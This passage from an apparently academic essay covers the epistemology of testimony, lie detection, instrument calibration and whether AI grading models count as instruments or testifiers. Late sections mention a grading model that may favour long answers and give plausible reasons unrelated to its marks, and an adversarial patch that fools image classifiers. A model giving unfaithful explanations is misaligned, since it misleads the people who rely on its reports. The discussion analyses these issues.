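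There is a narrow range of honesty rates in which monitoring is reliable and blind trust isn't. If a process counts as reliable when at least 90% of the beliefs it produces are true, blind trust needs 90% of statements to be honest, while monitoring needs about 89%. If the threshold is 50%, blind trust needs 50% and monitoring needs 46%. These gaps are small because people are bad at detecting lies. If they were good at it, monitoring could be reliable even where blind trust would be very unreliable. Michaelian's claim therefore depends on how well people detect lies, and it could be false for a better kind of monitoring.

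The implications for testimony in general are less clear. Michaelian accepts a version of Fricker's argument that hearers need reasons to think a speaker trustworthy, but denies that monitoring usually supplies those reasons. He is therefore moderately pessimistic, concluding that we know less from testimony than we suppose. Despite his title, he doesn't conclude that gullible people know as much as everyone else. *Against Credibility* (Shieber 2012) instead uses evidence about how people interact to reject the requirement to monitor. Anyone confident that people learn a great deal from each other will probably find Shieber's conclusion easier to accept.

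Herbert makes a narrower argument against reliabilists who require monitoring, presumably because they think hearers couldn't form beliefs reliably without it. But how reliable a process is depends on where someone uses it. Eyesight, for example, is reliable in daylight but not in thick fog. If most of what people say is true, believing them is reliable, and the hearer only has to understand and remember what they say. Herbert compares this to drawing from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Someone who wants mostly red marbles could inspect each one, but she would also succeed blindfolded.

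This argument would work even if people were excellent lie detectors, since it depends only on a high enough base rate of true statements. Herbert's evidence for a high base rate comes from social norms. Liars tend to feel guilty, the people they deceive resent it, and others disapprove. Herbert follows Paul Faulkner in treating these reactions as signs of a norm of truth-telling. Graham adds that liars risk losing prestige, help and even their place in the group, and that people who have internalised the norm tell the truth because they think it right. Mona Simion reaches a similar conclusion from a norm that speakers should assert only what they know. Because such a norm exists, speakers usually benefit from following it, since they gain a good reputation and are more likely to get help from others.

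The existence of a norm doesn't show that most people obey it. Drivers disapprove of speeding, but many of them speed. Still, Herbert's estimate is plausible. Levine thinks lying may be less common than the research literature reports. Bond and DePaulo mention a finding that the average person lies several times a day, but even that is compatible with a very high base rate of honesty, because people say many things in a day.

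Honest people can also be wrong, which matters more. If 95% of speakers are honest and 90% of the honest ones are right about the topic, only about 86% of speakers are both honest and right. On a subject such as next year's interest rates, the figure could be far lower without anybody lying. A norm against lying does little to prevent honest errors. Simion's norm prevents more of them because it also rules out asserting mere guesses, but speakers often don't realise that they are guessing. So the redundancy argument is strongest on everyday subjects, where Fricker already lets hearers assume that speakers are competent.

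### Good enough or best available?

A reliabilist can object that monitoring is more reliable than blind trust, even if blind trust is reliable. In the figures above, monitoring raises reliability from 90% to 91%, and the true gain may well be larger, since real hearers have more information than the judges in the experiments. Herbert grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that a method of forming a belief can be better without being necessary.

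In his example, Fatima asks Katya what she had for dinner three nights ago, and Katya remembers that it was pasta and tells her. Katya also keeps a written record of her meals. Checking the record too would be slightly safer, but it seems wrong to say that Fatima doesn't know the answer until she has checked it.

The reliabilist could make monitoring necessary by requiring people to use the most reliable process available to them, but this is too lenient when every available process is bad. If one process gives true beliefs 5% of the time and the others 3%, the best one still doesn't produce knowledge. Requiring a process that is both reliable and the best available would fix this, but Herbert thinks it is too strict. Suppose shops start to sell spectacles that are more accurate than normal human eyesight. People who don't wear them would no longer know what they see, even though their eyes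 work as well as ever. Likewise, nobody with a calculator on their phone could know anything by mental arithmetic.

Reliabilists can give a better answer than the one Herbert rejects. As he notes, Goldman's original theory counted a belief as justified if it came from a reliable process and no other reliable process available to the person would have led her not to hold it. This doesn't require people to use the best process every time. Fatima's belief meets the condition because the record would have confirmed what Katya said, but it wouldn't if the record said "soup". On this middle position, failing to check undermines justification only when checking would have changed the hearer's mind.

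This middle position gives little support to the view that hearers should watch speakers' faces, because it requires the check itself to be reliable. When 90% of statements are honest, only about 12% of the statements that the average judge rejects are lies. A hearer who relied on such judgments would be wrong about seven out of eight times when she disbelieved a speaker, so she should not regret leaving out this check. Comparing a claim with a written record, or with what she already knows, is much more likely to be reliable enough.

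Another defence of monitoring is that knowledge must come from the knower's own ability and not from luck. Herbert answers that understanding what people say is also an ability, as learning a second language shows. That seems right but incomplete. Fatima's grasp of English explains why she believes what Katya said, but we need Katya's memory to explain why it is true. If part of the credit for Fatima's true belief can go to Katya, the ability requirement doesn't favour monitoring. If none of it can, monitoring wouldn't satisfy the requirement either.

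Herbert leaves open that monitoring might be necessary for some reason other than reliability, for example because it is irrational to believe people without any regard to how their claims fit with one's other beliefs. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, says the leading objection to reliabilism is that it lacks a condition of this sort, such as rationality or responsibility. So the redundancy argument doesn't refute her view that a person who knows something must be able to defend it. But it makes that view harder to motivate, because much of the appeal of monitoring came from the thought that people who don't monitor will believe a lot of lies.

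### Evidence the experiments leave out

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch liars by watching them. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. Few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from what somebody else told them. The experiments exclude this by asking for a verdict on the spot. They also hide the speakers' motives and make everyone lie, including people who hardly ever would, so a judge can't use what she might know about someone's character.

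Herbert accepts that the experiments provide little evidence about whether people can catch false claims by comparing them with what they already believe. Mercier (2017) argues that people do this well. On his reading of the experimental evidence, they check whether what they hear is plausible and adjust their trust in a source to its competence and goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Sperber (2013) and Harris and colleagues (2018) as empirical replies to Michaelian and Shieber.

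A filter based on content could be much better than one based on manner. Suppose, hypothetically, that such a filter accepts 95% of truths and rejects 60% of falsehoods. When 90% of statements are true, about 96% of those it accepts will be true. Monitoring also makes the difference between reliable and unreliable beliefs over a wider range of conditions. If reliable means at least 90% true, this hearer's beliefs are reliable once about 79% of statements are true, whereas a hearer who trusts blindly needs 90%.

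The lie-detection studies are good evidence against requiring hearers to watch for nervousness and shifty eyes, but only weak evidence against requiring them to notice when a claim doesn't fit. Herbert's marble argument, however, applies to both kinds of monitoring. Where 95% of statements are true, hearers don't need a filter, even a very good one, to be right 90% of the time.

### Who keeps speakers honest?

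The formula treats h as a fixed fact about the hearer's surroundings, but speakers can respond to how much checking goes on. A liar can't lose his reputation unless somebody finds out that he lied. Suppose that a lie gains him £10 but would cost him £200 in lost business if it were discovered. On average, he loses money by lying if the chance of discovery is more than one in twenty, and gains if nobody ever checks. Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars and the people trying to catch them may have reached an equilibrium. If liars were much better at lying, people would tell the truth less often, and if liars were much easier to catch, few people would try to lie.

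Many people have internalised norms of honesty and would tell the truth even if they were certain not to be caught, which weakens the case that monitoring makes testimony more reliable. Michaelian argues in *The evolution of testimony*, against Sperber and his colleagues, that speakers' honesty does more than hearers' vigilance to keep communication reliable. Even if he is right, some speakers are honest only because they fear exposure, and a hearer who never checks anything relies on other people's checks to keep those speakers honest.

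A reliabilist can accept all of this and still say that the hearer is justified. Most passengers never inspect a train's brakes, and their confidence is reasonable because somebody else does. The argument about sanctions supports the claim that a community needs some people to discover some lies, which can happen long after the conversation and without anyone having watched the speaker's face. It doesn't follow that each hearer must monitor each speaker to gain knowledge from what he says.

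A hearer whose habits are well known is at greater risk. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars who can choose where to lie should pick the settings in which people are most trusting. If Polyanna's neighbours learn that she believes everything, the dishonest ones will bring their stories to her. The base rate for what people tell her may then fall well below the base rate for the town, which would make her method unreliable.

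### Averages and high stakes

A high base rate of true statements can also hide frequent errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose a woman hears 1,000 statements in a month. Of these, 970 are casual remarks, 99% of which are true, and 30 are claims made by people trying to sell her something, only half of which are true. If she believes everything, 97.5% of her new beliefs will be true, but half of the sales claims she relies on when spending money will be false.

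In her case, belief in a seller's claim comes from a very reliable process if we describe the process as "believing what people say", but not if we describe it as "believing sellers about their own goods". Reliabilists have no agreed way of choosing between such descriptions. The second seems better here because she can easily tell that she is dealing with a seller and knows that sellers have a motive to exaggerate. On that description, Herbert's argument does not show that she may believe the seller blindly, because the relevant base rate is 50%.

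A used-car buyer would do better to pay a mechanic than to watch the seller more closely. Suppose the seller says the car has never been in a crash, and half of such claims are true. If the buyer is as good as the average judge in the experiments and the seller seems honest to her, she can be about 54% confident that the car is undamaged. If a mechanic who passes 95% of undamaged cars and only 5% of damaged ones passes this car, she can be 95% confident.

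## What warrants taking an instrument's reading without checking the instrument?

The mechanic who inspects a used car for its buyer reads the oil pressure from a gauge without first testing the gauge, and the nurse writes down 38.9 °C without testing the thermometer. Neither device has a manner to watch or a motive to lie, so most of what philosophers say about monitoring speakers doesn't apply. On one view, the device's reliability is all the warrant a user needs. Other philosophers say the warrant also depends on the user's understanding of the device, or on the work of the people who keep it accurate.

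### Sosa on gauges and speakers

In *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006), Ernest Sosa defends the view that an instrument's reliability is enough to warrant taking its reading. He calls what an instrument conveys to its user a deliverance. A deliverance is reliable only if the instrument, given its construction and position, would not easily deliver a falsehood on that kind of subject. An ear thermometer that gives wrong figures for a cup of tea can still be reliable about patients if the nurse places it in the ear properly.

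An instrument can fail this condition even if a high share of its readings are true. Suppose a fuel gauge works normally except that it never drops below a quarter. If the owner nearly always refuels before the tank gets that low, 99% of its readings may be right. But one long drive would be enough to make it wrong, just when the driver most needed an accurate reading.

Sosa says we have a "paltry conception" of our gauges, as displays that somehow keep us informed. In his view, a driver who relies on the fuel gauge assumes it is reliable, but this assumption isn't a belief from which she infers that the tank is half full. If it were, her warrant would depend on her other beliefs about gauges, and few drivers have enough such beliefs.

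Sosa treats language as an instrument too. If a speaker is sincere and competent in the language, her words would not easily indicate that she thinks something she doesn't. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that people say many false things. If learning from testimony depended on its being generally reliable, they argue, we would learn nothing from it. But the sentence they quote from Sosa is about learning what a speaker thinks, and a man who sincerely gives the wrong location for the river still reveals where he thinks it is. Whether he is right is a separate question, and the answer can vary by subject, just as the thermometer is reliable for patients but not for tea.

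A better objection is that "not easily" may be too strict. Suppose a kitchen clock is running and correct, but its battery is so weak that it could easily have stopped an hour ago. Most people would say that someone who reads the time from it knows the time, though the clock seems to fail Sosa's test. Fricker raises a similar problem for testimony in *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019). She describes two kinds of case in which a hearer seems to know something that she could easily have been wrong about. Sosa's later theory can allow for such knowledge, but Fricker argues that it leaves open how to describe the hearer's circumstances.

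### Can anyone take a thermometer's word for it?

Stephen Wright (2014), in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, agrees that people can rely on both speakers and instruments, but argues that it makes sense to take a speaker's word and not an instrument's. A listener takes a speaker's word for something when she bases her belief on whatever justification the speaker has. If someone challenges her, she can pass the challenge on to the speaker. Taking a thermometer's word would mean treating it as if it had a justification, which it doesn't. Wright concludes that reliability can't fully explain how testimony justifies beliefs.

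The difference in attitude doesn't establish this by itself. It also makes sense to thank a speaker but not a thermometer, and nobody infers from this that gratitude supplies justification. Wright also appeals to the intuition that a listener is better off, other things being equal, when the speaker has better justification for what she says. A reliabilist can agree, because speakers with better justification are usually right more often. Wright needs the intuition to hold even when two speakers are equally reliable, and it is less obvious in that case.

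His point about passing on challenges is useful for instruments too. If a doctor doubts the 38.9 °C reading, the nurse can't refer him to the thermometer, but she can refer him to the technician who tests the hospital's thermometers. The technician knows nothing about this patient, but she can explain why the thermometer's readings are good, which may be what the doctor wants to know.

### Does the user have to understand the instrument?

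Keith Lehrer asks whether an instrument is trustworthy in itself or only for a particular person. Someone who understands an instrument may learn an important fact from it when someone else learns nothing. He suggests that this difference reflects the trustworthiness of the user, not of the instrument. He also claims that two people can read the same instrument and come to believe the same correct information, yet only the one who understands the instrument knows that the information is correct. Freiman and Miller contrast this with Sosa's view, because on Lehrer's view the user infers that a reading is true from background knowledge of the instrument's reliability.

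How demanding Lehrer's view is depends on what "understands" means. A nurse who can't read the display won't form the right belief, so every theory requires her to be able to read it. If she must also know how an infrared sensor works, hardly any nurse knows a patient's temperature. A more plausible requirement is that she know when the thermometer is likely to be wrong, for example that earwax can make it read low. *Believing on Trust* (2014) takes a similar position. It describes a disposition to believe a person or other source without inferring that the source is right, and suggests that this disposition can ground knowledge if it is discriminating and sensitive to defeaters.

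But this kind of understanding protects the nurse only from faults she can recognise. If a thermometer reads 0.6 °C low on every patient, she probably won't notice, so finding the fault depends on other people.

### Relying on makers and maintainers

In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg argues that someone who relies on an instrument depends on other people, though not in the way that a hearer depends on a speaker. Making and using instruments is a social practice whose norms require instruments to be interpretable and reliable. Because the practice exists, a user is entitled to expect that designers and manufacturers have met these norms, and even that somebody would have told her about any change that affects how she should use the device. For example, a nurse may assume that this year's model of a thermometer hasn't switched to Fahrenheit without notice.

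"Expect" here is closer to "demand" than to "predict". A manager can be entitled to expect her staff to arrive at nine and still predict that half of them will be late. So the entitlement wouldn't by itself make a reading likely to be right. To fill this gap, Goldberg argues that anyone familiar with social practices can infer that people probably follow the norms of a legitimate, ongoing practice, including the norms for instruments. He compares this with knowing that people who give directions are generally reliable and that used-car sellers are not.

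This is a good way to distinguish the nurse from BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman. His power is at least as reliable as her thermometer, but there is no practice of making or maintaining clairvoyance from which he could infer that it is reliable. But the inference is stronger for some practices than for others. Many offices have a rule that somebody puts the wall clock back when summer time ends, and in some of them the clock is still wrong in December.

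### The stopped clock

Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Say the clock stopped at 3:15 yesterday afternoon, and a traveller looks at it at 3:15 today. Her belief is true and seems justified, but she doesn't know the time, since the clock would have been wrong a minute later. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used similar examples in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge.

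Goldberg thinks fewer stopped-clock cases may be Gettier cases than philosophers have supposed, because the belief about the time may not be justified. Whether it is justified depends on whether anyone was supposed to keep the clock running. If the clock hangs in a railway station, a traveller is presumably entitled to expect the staff to notice that it has stopped. If they haven't noticed, this unmet expectation can defeat her justification even though she knows nothing about it. In a junk shop, nobody undertakes to keep the clocks running, so she isn't entitled to that expectation, and the case is a Gettier case as long as she was justified to begin with.

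Oddly, this means that a traveller loses her justification at the station but may keep it in the junk shop, even though a sensible traveller would rather rely on the station clock. Goldberg could reply that she has little justification to lose in the junk shop, because she has no reason to think that a clock there is running. That seems right, but it leaves very few stopped clocks that produce Gettier cases. One might be a friend's kitchen clock, which usually keeps good time although nobody owes visitors an accurate one. Goldberg expects some readers to dislike having fewer Gettier cases, but he regards this as a feature of his account, and he admits that the details raise difficult questions.

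The traveller can be blameless and still lack justification, so calling her belief unjustified because a stationmaster was careless is less harsh than it may seem. Some philosophers count the blue light in the widget factory as a defeater even if the visitor has never heard of it. Goldberg's account is more selective, since a hidden fault defeats a belief only if it reflects a failure by people the believer was entitled to rely on.

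### What a user should have known

Sometimes the believer herself has neglected a duty. Suppose a manufacturer emails a hospital's technician to warn her that one batch of thermometers reads 0.6 °C low, and she leaves the email unopened for a month. She still believes that the thermometers are accurate and is aware of no evidence to the contrary.

According to Goldberg's *Should have known* (2017), a person should have known something if she doesn't know it and other people have legitimate expectations of her that she could meet only by knowing it. This can be true even if her evidence at the time didn't put her in a position to know. The expectations can come from a social practice or from moral and epistemic standards. Nurses rely on the technician to read safety notices because that is part of her job, so she should have known about the batch. On Goldberg's view, the fact that she should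 have known can defeat her belief that the thermometers are accurate. He compares such cases with culpable ignorance in ethics, where not knowing is itself a fault and so doesn't excuse what a person does.

This also helps with the cases of Harman's letters about Donald and the developer's log file. Whether anyone is entitled to expect you to read the evidence matters more than how close at hand it is. You can leave a friend's letters unopened for a week without failing anybody, but a developer whose customers rely on her to read the log can't protect her warrant by not reading it.

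Evidentialists disagree, because they think justification depends only on the evidence a person has. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's 1985 statement that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions". They would say the technician's belief fits her evidence and her fault lies in how she does her job. Both sides can agree that she ought to open the email, so the disagreement makes little practical difference.

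Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, raises a more troubling objection. She argues that the appeal to social norms lets bad norms affect what is epistemically right. If no hospital expected its technicians to read safety notices, the unopened email would apparently not weaken the technician's warrant. Likewise, people in a new industry where nobody has yet agreed what to check would apparently keep their warrant without checking.

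Goldberg can reply that only legitimate practices count, and that some moral and epistemic expectations hold whatever the local custom. This raises the question of where those expectations come from, which a review of Goldberg's book *To the Best of Our Knowledge* compares to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love the pious because it is pious. We may be entitled to expect people to meet epistemic standards because those standards hold, or the standards may hold because we are entitled to expect people to meet them. Simion's objection is a threat only if the standards depend on the expectations.

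### How metrologists keep instruments reliable

Metrologists, who study measurement, have turned the expectation that instruments are maintained into written procedures. The basic procedure is calibration, in which a technician compares a thermometer, for example, with a more accurate reference at several temperatures and records the differences and their uncertainty. Calibration doesn't change the thermometer, but the technician then decides whether to adjust it, correct its readings or withdraw it.

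The reference needs calibrating too, against something better. A result is traceable if an unbroken chain of such comparisons connects it to the definition of the unit. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, and if the uncertainties are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that a national institute contributes 0.002 °C, an outside laboratory 0.008 °C and the hospital's own comparison 0.018 °C. The total is

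u = √(0.002² + 0.008² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.02 °C.

Doubling this gives ±0.04 °C, a range that should include the thermometer's true error about 95% of the time. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the hospital's own comparison, so paying for a better outside laboratory would barely reduce it.

The chain does not end in a perfect instrument. Freiman and Miller describe Eran Tal's work on atomic clocks, which realise the definition of the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from caesium-133. The definition assumes conditions that no real clock can meet, such as a temperature of absolute zero. The clocks therefore tick at slightly different rates, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures takes a weighted average and recalibrates the clocks if they drift too far apart.

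They also cite Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 °C but gave different readings in a lukewarm bath. Scientists used theories about the likely causes to reduce these differences, then used the best thermometers to develop the next generation. They didn't have to accept a gauge's own readings as proof that it was reliable. Sosa himself calls that kind of reasoning "clearly unacceptable" in a passage that Crispin Wright's *Frictional Coherentism* (2011) quotes.

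Freiman and Miller think that this history refutes Sosa, whose perfectly reliable instrument they call a "metaphysical fiction". But Sosa only requires that the instrument would not easily deliver a falsehood, and a reading is much less likely to be false if it includes an uncertainty. The patient's temperature is almost certainly not exactly 38.9 °C, but it may well be within 0.3 °C of that. Their examples are better evidence for Goldberg's point that users depend on other people. Sosa's driver can rely on her gauge without knowing anything about how it stays accurate because someone else knows.

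### Choosing a recalibration interval

A thermometer that was accurate in January may not be accurate in December, so someone has to decide how long it can go between calibrations. The standard guidance is *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022), from ILAC and OIML, the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology. It complements ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. According to a note in the guidelines, laboratories can maintain traceability by setting how often they calibrate, controlling the measurement process and making intermediate checks. An intermediate check is a quick test between calibrations, such as trying a thermometer on a heat source at 37 °C once a month.

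As an example with invented figures, suppose a hospital is deciding how often to calibrate its thermometers, which it wants to be within 0.30 °C of the true temperature. It has calibrated one of them every six months without adjusting it, and found errors of +0.02, +0.05, +0.07 and +0.10 °C at months 0, 6, 12 and 18. The thermometer has drifted by 0.08 °C in 18 months, or about 0.0044 °C a month.

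The true rate could be higher, because each calibration is itself uncertain by 0.04 °C. If the two uncertainties are independent, the difference between the first and last results is uncertain by about 0.057 °C, so the drift could be as fast as 0.0076 °C a month. The hospital plans for 0.01 °C a month to be safe. If L is the limit, e the size of the latest error, U the uncertainty of the calibration and r the planned rate of drift, then the longest acceptable interval is

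t = (L − e − U) / r = (0.30 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 0.01 = 16 months.

The hospital chooses 12. Even at the end of that time, the error should be no more than 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.26 °C. If 38 °C counts as a fever, a nurse who uses the thermometer properly and reads 38.9 °C can be confident that the patient has one. A reading of 38.1 °C wouldn't justify the same confidence.

The earlier edition, ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), lists several methods for revising intervals. The hospital's calculation is a simple version of the control-chart method, which follows the results over time. The "staircase" method revises the interval after each calibration, using only the latest result. For example, the hospital might lengthen the interval whenever the error is below 0.24 °C and shorten it whenever the error is above 0.30 °C.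 This takes less work but can miss drift. If the error went from −0.15 to +0.15 °C in six months, the staircase rule would lengthen the interval both times, although the thermometer had drifted by the full permitted error.

A longer interval also puts more readings in doubt if the thermometer fails a calibration. If the next calibration finds an error of 0.45 °C, nobody knows when the thermometer crossed the limit, so every reading since the previous calibration is suspect. At 20 readings a day, that is about 7,300 readings after 12 months and about 3,650 after six. The hospital might therefore prefer six months even though the drift would allow 16, particularly if doctors use the readings to make decisions they can't reverse.

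### When the schedule is not enough

The calculation works only if thermometers drift slowly and predictably. If a nurse drops one on a hard floor, it may be wrong by a degree from then on, and no one could predict this from its history. Suppose that 0.2% of thermometers develop an unnoticed fault like this each month. With calibration every 12 months, a faulty thermometer stays in use for six months on average, so about 1.2% are faulty at any time. In a hospital with 200 thermometers, that is two or three. A monthly check that caught every such fault would reduce the share to about 0.1%. So intermediate checks are worth having even if annual calibration is enough to correct for drift.

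The conditions of use also have to resemble the conditions of the test. If the technician calibrated the thermometer in a warm room, her results are poor evidence of how it will perform in a cold ambulance. Makers usually state the range of conditions in which an instrument will meet its specification. Duede considers whether scientists can rely on deep-learning models as they rely on instruments, but a model may not come with a stated range.

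Finally, someone has to be responsible for maintaining the instrument. When GSO, the Gulf states' standards body, adopted the ILAC and OIML guidelines under the same title in October 2025, it said they were meant to help laboratories set calibration intervals for equipment "under their control". A nurse might bring her own thermometer to work that is the same model as the hospital's and happens to be just as accurate. Sosa would presumably say her readings are as good as anyone else's. But the thermometer isn't on the technician's list, so nobody will calibrate it next year or look for it if the manufacturer recalls the batch. The nurse can rely on it today if it is new, but she will have less and less reason to do so unless she does the technician's job herself.

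## Is an AI component an instrument, a testifier or neither?

Like a thermometer, the developer's grading model is a manufactured device that turns an input into an output. But it also resembles a human speaker, because it can put its verdict into words and offer an explanation if she asks for one.

Whether an AI component is compared to an instrument or a testifier matters because people have different reasons for not monitoring each. A nurse can rely on a temperature reading without checking it because the sensor responds to heat in the same way every time and a technician tests it. A traveller can believe a stranger either because she may presume that a rational person tells the truth, as Burge argues, or because most people obey norms against lying. If the grading model is neither an instrument nor a testifier, the developer can't use these reasons and needs another.

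### Duede on instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI component is neither an instrument nor a testifier. He is writing about deep learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers in a large network (its weights) until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Language models are networks of this kind. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, and asks what justifies this reliance. He thinks past accuracy alone isn't enough, so he considers how people rely on instruments and experts.

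Some instruments work through a physical process that connects them to what they measure. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation passing through a gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons, until there is enough charge to detect. If the voltage across the gas is high enough, this has to happen. A user needs good reason to believe that such a process exists, but she doesn't have to understand it. Alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes although astronomers of his time didn't know how the lenses magnified. Such users need to know the conditions in which the instrument behaves consistently, which they can find out by testing.

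Duede denies that a network is connected to the world in this way, because a network is a mathematical function and its output depends only on that function and the input. A computer does the arithmetic, but anyone who did it on paper would get the same mark.

Whether an AI component works like an instrument seems to depend on whether the causal chain behind its output starts from the fact that the user wants to know about. When a network classifies a photograph of a galaxy, light from the galaxy caused the pattern of pixels, and the pixels determine the output. The network's computation doesn't rule it out as an instrument, since a digital thermometer also does some arithmetic between its sensor and its display. But suppose that a developer's product tells a customer she has 30 days to return a coat, and a model marks this answer "right". Overnight the company shortens the period to 14 days,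 and nobody updates the model's instructions. The answer is now wrong, but the model receives the same text and gives it the same mark. A working thermometer doesn't miss a fever in this way, because the patient's heat acts on the sensor.

The developer could restore the connection by supplying the current policy with every answer, but there would still be no law relating the wording of an answer to a correct mark. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands with heat in a lawlike way, so a thermometer that works in Paris will also work in Prague. The model's training picks up whatever patterns separated good answers from bad ones in the examples, which might include length or a confident tone. So Duede seems right that the developer can't rely on her model the way Galileo relied on his telescope, but the lack of a law is a better reason for this than the lack of a cause.

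Other instruments follow a procedure that people designed on known principles. Duede's main example is a computer simulation, which approximates solutions to equations that nobody can solve exactly, such as those for a double pendulum. No one can check every step of a long simulation, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that simulations therefore pose a new problem for epistemology. Duede thinks the unchecked steps are harmless, because scientists know the equations, the method of approximation and the conditions in which the method works. They would have no such justification for trusting a program that guessed at random, even if its guesses happened to be correct.

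People know a network's procedure only at the lowest level. Anyone with the weights can read them, and the steps for combining them are well understood. But nobody can state the general rule that the weights implement, such as "pass an answer if it gives the right number of days and doesn't invent an exception", or say when that rule would fail.

Interpretability researchers study the insides of networks, partly in the hope of finding such rules. In 2022 Duede judged that they had made little progress. Most of their methods were local. A saliency map, for example, shows which parts of one input the output is most sensitive to. Such maps had proved fragile. Duede also saw no good reason to believe that networks contain general rules that people could understand. But he pointed out that these methods weren't designed to find general rules, so their failure to find any is weak evidence that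 there are none.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports that work on explainable AI has since given scientists more ways to test opaque systems and a little more understanding of them. One common method is to build a second, simpler model that explains the first, but nobody can guarantee that the explanation matches how the first model reached its result. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, says that interpretability research keeps revealing unexpected complexity inside large language models. This is progress, but scientists are still far from having a rule for these systems with a statement of when it holds, as they do for a simulation.

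The developer could benefit from knowing much less than the whole rule. If researchers found that length alone raises the chance of a "right" mark, she would have an undercutting defeater for the "right" marks on long answers. Tests from the outside can also reveal such faults. Koskinen describes how Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful printed patch that makes image classifiers classify a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works, but developers who know about it can allow for it.

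Duede last compares networks with experts. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still believe the theorem, because the mathematician is well regarded and her peers have reviewed the proof. Her reputation and the peer review are reasons to think that good reasons for the theorem exist. Duede holds that they count only if those good reasons, in this case the proof, do exist. He argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, its opacity prevents anyone from evaluating them.

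Language models make this step harder to defend, because they can write down their reasons. The grading model might fail an answer and explain that the policy gives the customer 14 days, not the 30 stated in the answer. Anyone who has the policy can check that without knowing what happened inside the network, just as a reviewer can check a proof without looking inside the mathematician's brain. Duede could reply that the written reason may have had nothing to do with the mark, which would matter for the marks nobody checks. If the model fails answers for being short and then produces a plausible reason, it will sooner or later fail a short answer that is right. And nobody reads the reasons in the developer's pipeline, so she has no more support for an individual mark than if the model had written none.

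Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning belongs to a new category, which people justify by observing the model and experimenting on it. He says little about how this would work. It seems similar to how people learned when to rely on litmus, except that they had a stable chemical reaction to study. In a footnote, Duede resists the comparison, saying that a network is a mathematical function and not a physical device. It is hard to see why this matters to a developer who wants to know when the marks are right.

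### Do models testify?

Some philosophers have asked whether people can believe a machine in the way they believe a stranger who gives no reasons. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that the usual theories of testimony rule this out, because they assume that a testifier intends to inform, is responsible for the truth of what she says, and is someone a hearer can trust. Freiman keeps these assumptions because he thinks dropping them would blur the distinction between people and machines. He also doesn't think believing a chatbot is like reading a fuel gauge, since theories of instruments deal with signs and leave out the content of sentences. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs, for cases in which the source is a machine and the content is in natural language.

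Christopher Green thinks this extra category is unnecessary. If a person and a machine give someone the same information, and she understands and experiences both messages in the same way, he counts both as testimony. A machine may be able to testify even though there is nobody behind its words to question, since readers can't question a dead author either, and a chatbot can reply.

Freiman and Miller take a middle position. They call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to seem to users much like testimony, and if it follows a norm similar to those for human speakers in the same setting. An automated gate announcement at an airport qualifies. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler would also require the machine to be capable of insincerity. Some machines meet this requirement. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that "your call is third in line" may give whatever number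 the designers think will keep callers from hanging up. But Freiman and Miller consider the requirement too strict because it excludes the gate announcement, which has the same function whether a person or a computer makes it.

Unlike a grading model's mark, the gate announcement passes on a decision that somebody has already made. Elizabeth Fricker calls such announcements "fake testimony", but says that passengers can still believe them because they relay what is known.

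Goldberg holds that a thermometer's makers vouch for it in general, while a speaker vouches for the particular thing she says. Against this, Freiman and Miller imagine a constable who wants to know how his wife is. A paperboy, a woman on a balcony and a neighbour pass the question along and bring back the answer that she is fine, and each vouches only for having relayed the message accurately. This is a good reply to Goldberg, but the chain starts with the wife, who knows how she is. When the grading model marks an answer, there may be nobody who has ever judged that answer, in which case the mark can't relay anyone's knowledge.

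Freiman and Miller also list ways in which machines' assertions differ from people's. One is out of date, since chatbots no longer need a script for each setting. But it still matters that machines make different mistakes from people. A payment system once charged a driver US$81 billion for a tank of petrol, an error no cashier would have made. Someone who is good at catching human errors may therefore be bad at catching a model's.

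Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, develops the idea of quasi-testimony for newer systems. In AI-testimony, an AI generates a statement, an algorithm delivers it with no other person directly involved, and someone perceives it much as she would a statement from a human. In the developer's pipeline, a program receives the marks and nobody perceives them, so the same mark would be AI-testimony on a reviewer's screen but not in the database. This distinction makes sense because Freiman is classifying ways in which people acquire beliefs, and nobody acquires a belief from an unread mark. However, his concept doesn't help decide whether the program should act on an unread mark.

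Petruzella thinks that most people already treat chatbots as informants, a term from Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker). People challenge what chatbots tell them, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. Petruzella mainly criticizes people who do all this and then dismiss whatever a chatbot says about its own inner states, but allows that developers may consistently treat outputs as data. But how people treat a source doesn't settle what they are entitled to believe, since Polyanna, for example, treats everyone as an excellent informant.

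Petruzella's warning about training may be more useful to the developer. If training shapes what a system says about its own inner states, those statements are suspect whether they affirm or deny such states. The same worry seems to apply if the developer asks the grading model whether it favours long answers, so she would have to test a "no" like any other output.

### Using a source without taking its word

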